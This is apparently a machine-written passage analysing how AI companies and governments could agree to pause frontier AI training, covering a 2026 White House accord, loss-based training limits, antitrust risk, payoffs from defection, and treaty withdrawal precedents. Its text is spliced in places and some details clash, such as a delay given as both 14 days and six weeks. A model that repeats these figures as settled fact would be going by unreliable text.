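On 29 September Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that developers of frontier models are supposed to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and give a board committee oversight of the whole system. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

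The accord has more signatories than Amodei's first step had, but it requires less. Companies don't have to give an outside auditor a desk in the building or the right to publish. The accord sets no limit on training and no legal penalty for ignoring its terms, although Trump called them "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei said the accord was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

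The accord didn't need a threshold, because a company that carried out these audits alone would lose little. It resembles the "broad but shallow" treaties that Barrett describes, and the fact that six companies signed it is not evidence that as many would sign a pause.

### OpenAI's proposed limit

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI. He wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of one). Lower perplexity means better predictions.

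GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematics problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities at a loss between about 0.68 and 0.70. Measuring loss has an advantage over a compute cap because loss falls when a developer finds a better algorithm, even if the developer uses no more chips.

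But companies can't yet compare their scores, because each tests its models on its own private code and divides text into tokens differently. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its loss per token lower (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one company splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. The second model would appear to have reached Pachocki's danger zone, although it is no better than the first. Companies could avoid this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters and letting an outside body test every model on the same secret text.

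Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised a different objection on 4 December. The loss measures pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for high-scoring answers. Kaplan argued that if a limit covered only pretraining, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index.

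Pachocki's proposal is still closer to a usable pledge than the earlier offers because it includes a rule for when the limit would end. It does not specify which developers must agree before the limit binds any of them. The developers would also have to choose the first limit and decide what progress in monitoring would justify crossing it.

### What the companies did alone

On 30 November, Amodei called for new laws and announced two measures at Anthropic. The company postponed pretraining its next model from November to at least January. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Safety and security staff may use the model during the wait, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026).

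Parekh also reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security. It has stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei described the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommended, as BNN Bloomberg reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The gap roughly indicates how much a conditional pledge could add. Anthropic will wait two weeks whatever its rivals do, and its chief executive supports a wait of two or three months if the law imposes it on every frontier developer. Anthropic has not promised to adopt the longer wait if its rivals voluntarily do the same.

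Investors didn't seem worried by the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, though the announcement may not have been the reason. Amodei called six weeks a substantial sacrifice in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that their company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". The Rupture Brief notes that they named no outside verifier. If the account is accurate, a leading company can pause for a time without a promise from anyone else. But rivals learned of the pause about two months later, too late for it to encourage them to pause at the same time.

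Amodei also wrote on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons was that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Six days later he backed a global pause that included China, to which that reason would not apply.

### What changed because another company had pledged

Altman's promise on embedded evaluators, made within hours of Anthropic's, is the best evidence that one company's pledge influenced another. But the influence is uncertain, because Altman said pacing had been a main topic inside OpenAI for weeks. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as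 fast as a year earlier.

OpenAI and Anthropic also matched each other in publishing training scores. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's figures would show competitors where it stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this passage, which links to Amodei's September essay. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI and added, "More than Anthropic did!" Twelve days after Pachocki's post, Kaplan published Anthropic's curve.

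Both exchanges were about information, and no company is known to have delayed a training run because another had promised to. Anthropic's six-week delay came after OpenAI's September pause, but Amodei attributed the delay to a higher standard of safety, and OpenAI disclosed its pause only that day. Musk and Hassabis endorsed slowing down but did not announce how their own companies would do it.

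Amodei instead attributes copying between companies to competition for recruits. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This "race to the top" needs no activation condition, and it may work well for embedded evaluators or published scores. It is less likely to work for a long pause, because a rival that keeps training may gain more in customers and money than it loses in recruits.

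Anthropic could easily write a more useful offer, promising to extend its wait to 60 days once OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI had published the same promise and let in evaluators who could check that they kept it. Each company would know exactly what the others would commit to in return for its signature, but such precise terms could also expose the companies to lawsuits.

### Coordinated pausing and antitrust law

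*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out the best-developed scheme for companies to stop together. In this scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses the related research and notifies the others, which pause similar work. They then study the capability and add safeguards, and resume only when they meet set safety thresholds. Suppose one company finds that its new model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. Its rivals would also stop work on models likely to have that ability, so the company that reported the danger wouldn't be the only one to lose time.

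Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a coordinated pause. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree with one another to pause, or each agree to pause when a shared auditor finds a failure in any company's model. In the fourth, a law requires tests and pauses.

The first three differ greatly in legal risk under the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition, but they automatically condemn some kinds, including plain agreements to limit output. An agreed pause is an agreement to stop developing products. Felstead considers the voluntary version fairly safe because each company decides alone, without an agreement. A formal pact is the riskiest. The shared auditor makes the arrangement easier to defend, but one company's failed test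 would still restrict another's output.

The terms that make a pledge credible also help an antitrust plaintiff, because a written threshold, a duty to notify rivals and a penalty for leaving are all good evidence of an agreement. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks, but a company's lawyers would have to plan for years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses.

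A public conditional offer can be legally risky even if no rival agrees to it. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts. Its chief executive had told investors that Valassis would stop fighting for market share and raise prices if its only rival left its customers alone. The commission treated this as an invitation to collude. An offer to pause AI development to prevent a catastrophe has a much better purpose, but it also depends on rivals doing their part.

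Amodei asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let competitors discuss safety, which governments would have to permit but not join. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before working on safety. That is true of evaluators and audits, but less clearly true of a joint limit on training. An American waiver would also not protect companies in Europe. Constantin explains that the European Union abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only comparable protection for standards agreed between competitors covers environmental sustainability.

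On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. The leaders' posts alone look like weak evidence, since they set no limit and the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that plaintiffs must allege more than parallel behaviour. But the suit could make company lawyers wary of the precise terms a conditional pledge needs. The White House Accord doesn't remove this risk, because a president can't exempt companies from private lawsuits by signing a document with them.

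### When governments are the parties

The antitrust problem largely disappears if governments make the pledge, because a treaty between states is not a conspiracy between companies. Felstead notes that a company isn't conspiring either if it stops because a law requires it to. American companies may also lobby together for such a law, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that the Sherman Act generally doesn't apply to joint efforts to influence legislation.

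Governments can also bind companies that would not volunteer. An agreement among five developers leaves a sixth free to hire their researchers and take their customers, while a national law covers all six and any company founded later. A board can drop a voluntary policy in an afternoon, perhaps under shareholder pressure, but repealing a law usually requires the legislature.

In other respects governments face a harder task than companies. American companies can sue one another in courts they all accept, and they learn what their rivals are doing from staff who move between them. The US and Chinese governments have no such court and far less contact. Anthropic's embedded evaluators would not reassure China unless China trusted them or could send its own. Amodei thinks the two governments could most easily agree to ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons.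 He expects joint testing before release to be harder and a speed limit on self-improving AI to be harder still.

In 2026, AI companies and the US government each expected the other to act. OpenAI argued in June that governments should decide the pace of AI development, and in November Amodei asked for legislation. Trump told the companies to police themselves.

Congress could use the companies' own figures to break this deadlock. It could require every American frontier developer to observe Anthropic's 14-day wait immediately, and extend the wait to 60 days once China had imposed the same rule. If China refused, American companies would risk losing only two weeks per model. A waiting period would be harder to check than a compute cap, because inspectors would have to know what a company's staff were using the model for.

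## Lapse and withdrawal after a party defects

Suppose a pause has begun and inspectors confirm that one country is training a model above the cap. The pledge could release all the other members, or release them only if participation has fallen below the threshold. It could loosen everyone's obligations in proportion to the violation, or require the others to keep pausing and punish the violator. The choice of rule affects whether a government expects to gain by cheating, and how much the others lose if it cheats anyway.

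### Four responses compared

The same five identical states are now in a unanimous pause with no end date. Each gets 7 per period, but a state that secretly resumes training gets 12 per period until the others detect it, T periods later. δ is the weight a government gives to a payoff one period from now, so a government with a δ of 0.9 values 10 in the next period as much as 9 today.

A state that keeps pausing gets 7 + 7δ + 7δ² + … = 7/(1 − δ). If detection ends the pause for everyone, a state that cheats gets 12 for each of the T periods before detection and 0 afterward, for a total of 12(1 − δᵀ)/(1 − δ). Staying is therefore at least as good as cheating when δᵀ is at least 5/12. This requires a δ of at least 0.42 if detection takes one period and 0.80 if it takes four. The table gives the same calculation for each response.

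| Response | Violator's payoff after detection | Each other state's payoff | δ needed if T = 1 | δ needed if T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is released | 0 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| Members are released only if fewer than four remain | 12 | 4 | None is enough | None is enough |
| Obligations loosen in proportion (the violator dropped half its sacrifice) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| The pause continues and the violator loses 8 per period | 4 | 4 | 0.63 | 0.89 |

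Releasing everyone from the pledge is a strong deterrent if governments believe it will happen. But the other four would each lose 4 per period by resuming the race, so a violator may expect them to continue pausing and let it keep its 12.

With a threshold of four, the pause formally continues after the first state cheats, because four members remain. A second violation would end it. The second violator would get 9 until detected, rather than 4 for staying, so deterring it would require δ to be at least 0.56 if detection takes one period and 0.86 if it takes four. Each state therefore has a reason to be the first to leave, and the remaining four are harder to keep in the pause than the original five.

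Loosening the limits in proportion to a violation deters cheating as well as lifting them entirely does, because halving the violation halves both what the violator gains and what it later loses. After a half-size violation, it also keeps half of the pause in place. But the other members must match the size of the violation. If they loosened the limits by only a fifth because one of five members had left, a state that had fully resumed training would still get 9.6.

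If the others keep pausing, only a penalty separate from the pause itself can deter the violator. The penalty must exceed 5 per period, and must be larger still if detection is slow, because the violator keeps what it gained before it was caught. This response harms the loyal members least, but it requires them to impose a heavy penalty on a country that may be the United States or China.

### A lead that outlasts detection

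These figures assume that a violator loses its advantage when the others catch it. If its secret model instead leaves it with a lead worth 5 per period after the pause collapses, δ must be at least 0.71 rather than 0.42 when detection takes one period. If the lead is worth 7 or more per period, cheating is the better choice however much the government cares about the future, because being caught leaves it no worse off than complying.

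The other parties have to detect a violation early enough to respond before the defector gains a decisive lead. If inspectors need three months to find a violation, a panel needs one month to confirm it, and the other countries need two months to restart their own projects, the response takes six months. A government that expects a decisive lead within five months can ignore the threat that others will restart.

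Ruritania's text makes the response slower still by giving a violator sixty days to stop. In that time, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform about 2 × 10²⁶ operations, twice the cap. The violator could finish training its model, stop on the sixtieth day and keep the model. The text should at least require the violator to delete it.

A fixed end date also weakens the threat, because a violator has less to lose as the date approaches. If detection takes four months and governments weigh all months equally, a government gains by cheating once six months remain. It gains 5 a month for the four months before detection and loses 7 a month for the two months after. Governments that foresee this may treat the pause as ending six months early, which gives them a reason to cheat earlier still. A good chance of renewal would help. But Finke (2026) warns in *International Agreements to Limit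 Frontier AI* that developers who expect no renewal could spend the last months preparing to scale up.

### The default rules of treaty law

If the drafters don't specify a response, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supplies one. Under Article 54, a party may withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no terms on ending or leaving it, Article 56 gives no right to withdraw unless the parties intended one or the nature of the treaty implies one. A state using such a right must give at least twelve months' notice. Ruritania's text has no exit clause, so a party that regretted joining would normally need everyone's consent to leave early.

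Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty normally stays in force after its membership falls below the minimum needed for it to take effect. If the United States left Ruritania's pause, the treaty would still bind China. Drafters who want the activation condition to apply throughout the pause have to write that into the text, and the provision should cover the loss of a named state as well as a fall in total membership.

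Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers material breaches, which means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. A training run at ten times the cap would surely count, but a late report on chips probably wouldn't. The other parties can unanimously suspend or end the treaty, either for everyone or only between themselves and the violator. A party specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Suspending a treaty with one party is useful for a trade agreement but not for a pause, because the United States can't resume training only in relation to China while staying paused in relation to everyone else.

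The most relevant rule lets any innocent party suspend its obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position. Disarmament treaties are the standard example, and an AI pause would probably qualify. However, the Convention requires a state to notify the others and wait three months before acting on a breach, except in cases of special urgency. A pledge can replace these rules with its own, so its drafters can choose any of the four responses.

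A state might also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. Finke thinks the most likely case is an outsider gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members. But the Convention excludes changes that the parties foresaw, and the drafters of an AI pause treaty would foresee this one.

### The naval treaties of 1922 and 1936

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy. After a minimum term of about fourteen years, any party could end the treaty for all five by giving two years' notice, and it didn't need a reason. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended two years later.

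During talks on a replacement, Britain wanted to reduce the largest permitted battleship gun from 16 inches to 14, mainly to save money, according to Navy General Board, a naval history site. Few people expected Japan to accept. The new *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, which Britain, France and the United States signed in London in March 1936, therefore made the lower limit conditional. The maximum would be 14 inches, but it would rise to 16 if any party to the Washington treaty failed to agree to the lower limit before the new treaty took effect, or by 1 April 1937 at the latest.

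Japan refused the 14-inch limit on battleship guns, so the limit rose to 16 inches. The American navy had designed its next battleships to take either four-gun 14-inch turrets or three-gun 16-inch turrets, and it switched to the 16-inch guns. Britain had already begun two ships with 14-inch guns and kept those guns. Because it had acted on the stricter limit before knowing whether the others would accept it, Britain made the kind of wasted sacrifice that a conditional pledge is supposed to prevent.

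Article 25, the treaty's "escalator clause", applied if a country outside the treaty authorized or built a ship above the limits. Each party could then exceed the limits as far as it thought its security required, but it first had to tell the others exactly what it planned and why. After that, the parties had three months to negotiate the smallest increase they could accept.

The three powers used this clause in 1938, after Japan refused to say whether it was building larger battleships. By the end of June they had agreed to raise the maximum size from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. Japan was building the *Yamato*, a ship of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns. The clause let the parties loosen the limits without abandoning them, but they couldn't set the new limit to match Japan's ships because they didn't know how large those ships were.

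Three months of talks was a small delay for a navy, because a battleship took years to build, but it would be a long delay in AI. A rule in Article 26 would transfer more easily. The article let a party change its building programme after other changes of circumstances, but it did not count a fellow member's construction within the limits as such a change. An AI pledge could similarly rule out withdrawal on the ground that a rival was training right up to the cap.

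### The American nuclear test moratorium

In 1992 Congress made an American ban on nuclear testing depend on what other countries did. The Senate passed an early version by 68 votes to 26. According to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Testing Ban*, that version stopped tests for nine months, then allowed up to 15 safety and reliability tests before a ban began at the end of September 1996. The ban would end if the Commonwealth of Independent States, an association of former Soviet republics, tested after that date.

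The final law was much broader, lifting the prohibition if any "foreign state" tested after that date. The U.S. Code's *Testing of nuclear weapons* section still has this wording. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998. Their tests hardly affected the balance between Washington and Moscow, but on a plain reading they ended the American ban permanently. Under the Senate's earlier version, they would not have lifted the ban. An AI pledge with a similarly broad trigger could collapse because a minor developer broke the cap, even if its model was far behind everyone else's.

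The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, even though its legal ban on testing has ended. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) explains that successive presidents kept the moratorium as a policy. The country had little desire to resume testing because it had already conducted 1,054 tests and had other ways to check its warheads. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, argues that renewed testing would help Russia and China catch up. An AI leader has much less reason to keep pausing once a violation releases it from its pledge, because the violator's next model might overtake its own.

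The policy is also easier to reverse than the law was. In October 2025 Trump said the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries. As of December, it was unclear whether American policy would change.

### Notice periods and breakout time

In nuclear negotiations, breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb if it abandoned its limits. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran restricted the country's uranium and centrifuges to raise this from two or three months to about a year. For an AI pause, the equivalent is the time a state would need to resume training and pull ahead.

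A country that had only switched off 100,000 H100s could pass 10²⁶ operations within about a month of restarting them. Members could lengthen this breakout time by moving chips into storage abroad, but that would also slow an honest state's response to a violator that had hidden some chips. The United States would need 24 to 36 months to resume nuclear testing. It can tolerate that delay because it already has a tested arsenal. But a country that needed that long to restart AI development could not credibly threaten to match a violator.

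A notice period applies when a government openly announces that it is leaving. The government remains bound by the cap until the period ends, and inspectors can keep watching it. The other members can use the time to persuade it to stay or to prepare their own projects. If they need two months to restart, a one-month notice period could give a well-prepared leaver a month's head start, while a three-month period would remove it.

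The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons, requires a member that wants to withdraw to give three months' notice and state the "extraordinary events" that have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving with one day's notice, arguing that the rest of the notice period had already run in 1993. Many members have never recognized this withdrawal, but North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. A pledge should specify that if a party suspends its notice and later decides to leave, the full notice period starts again.

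A notice period can also be too long. Finke imagines an outsider that obtains enough chips to match the leading members and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice, which would let members leave before the outsider could use the data centre. If the members need two months to restart, a notice period between two and four months would protect them from one another and from the outsider. If they need five months, no notice period can protect them from both.

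### When the violation is disputed

Inspectors would also raise false alarms, perhaps two or three a year among ten honest members. A pledge therefore needs a stage between full compliance and lapse, as current arguments over nuclear testing show. According to the Congressional Research Service, the State Department has reported since 2019 that Russia has conducted nuclear experiments with some explosive yield, and has also questioned China's conduct. The United States thinks the test ban treaty forbids any yield, but Russia and China may think it permits very small yields, and better sensors can't settle that disagreement.

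The American government has responded partly by seeking more information. It has held confidential talks with China about suspected tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). On 30 September it set off an underground chemical explosion to improve its ability to detect small nuclear ones, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) explains that the experiment imitated a kind of test China is alleged to conduct in secret, in which the explosion takes place in a large cavity that muffles the shock. By October, the US was also pushing for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites, according to Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal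 nuclear site visits*.

Members of an AI pause would have less time for this. They could require a suspect to freeze the site within a day and answer questions within a week. Meanwhile, the others could assemble staff and data for their own projects but not begin training. If the suspect refused to cooperate, the cap could loosen by a fixed amount after thirty days. Governments that chose to keep talking should state in writing that they reserve their rights. Under Article 45 of the Vienna Convention, a state that knows of a breach and carries on as before may lose the right to invoke that breach.

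Punishment needs a procedure that the violator can't block. The Iran nuclear deal reversed the usual effect of a veto in the UN Security Council. After a complaint, the old sanctions returned in thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in 2025, but Russia and China rejected the result. The procedure formally restored the sanctions but didn't make every major power enforce them.

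### Withdrawal terms in the draft AI treaties

MIRI's draft treaty has no lapse clause. If a member cheats, the others punish it and keep pausing. The agreement has no end date, and Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades.

Under MIRI's draft agreement, a member may withdraw after extraordinary events but must give twelve months' notice. During that year, it must help the other members confirm that it won't be able to build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it leaves, it remains a possible target for cyberattacks or military strikes. The draft's commentary suggests stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips.

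These terms would remove most of the reason to leave if a government obeyed them. A small country might, but a United States or China that had decided to race would be very unlikely to ship its chips abroad first, and the other could not attack its data centres without risking a war between nuclear powers. Shut-off switches would be more credible because they would already be in place, but each country would have to trust its rival not to use them in an unrelated crisis.

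Finke proposes a shorter commitment, with limits that would last five years. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing them. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the limits for two years or end them. A member could leave on four months' notice in response to extraordinary events, a shorter notice period than in most of the 86 international agreements in a survey Finke cites. Finke includes the withdrawal clause only because an outsider might develop frontier AI.

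### Easy exit or hard exit

A government may refuse a pledge it can't leave, since its view of AI could change a lot within a year. Finke adds that a state that can't lawfully withdraw is more likely to cheat. Open withdrawal is better for the other parties than secret training because it gives them a warning.

But every member's right to leave makes the pause less reliable for the rest. Suppose five states begin a three-year pause, and after the first year each has an independent 30 percent chance of discovering that the pause hurts it. If any state can then leave, and one departure ends the pause, the chance that all five stay is only 17 percent. Each state can expect a payoff of 7 in the first year and about 2.4 over the next two, or 9.4 in total.

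If nobody can leave, the result depends on how much a disappointed state loses. If it loses 1 a year, each state's expected total at signing is 16.2, and all five are better off with no exit. If it loses 30 a year, the expected total is −1.2 and nobody signs. Hard exit is therefore better when a disappointed state would lose little, and easy exit is better when governments fear very large losses.

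Treaties that allow withdrawal only after "extraordinary events" are meant to limit it to disasters, but each government judges for itself what is extraordinary. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build missile defences that the treaty prohibited. An AI pledge could instead list the permitted reasons for withdrawal, such as a confirmed violation or an outsider's training run above the cap. It could also bar withdrawal for the first year, like the voting compact's blackout period but longer.

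Drafters can reduce the advantage of leaving without making it impossible to leave. They could release all the remaining members on the day a withdrawal takes effect, at the end of a notice period, and let inspectors stay until then. A government that wanted to escape a bad agreement could still leave, but one that hoped to get ahead while its rivals stayed paused would lose that advantage. This works only if the rivals can be ready to restart by the end of the notice period, so they would have to keep some chips, staff and training plans ready throughout the pause.
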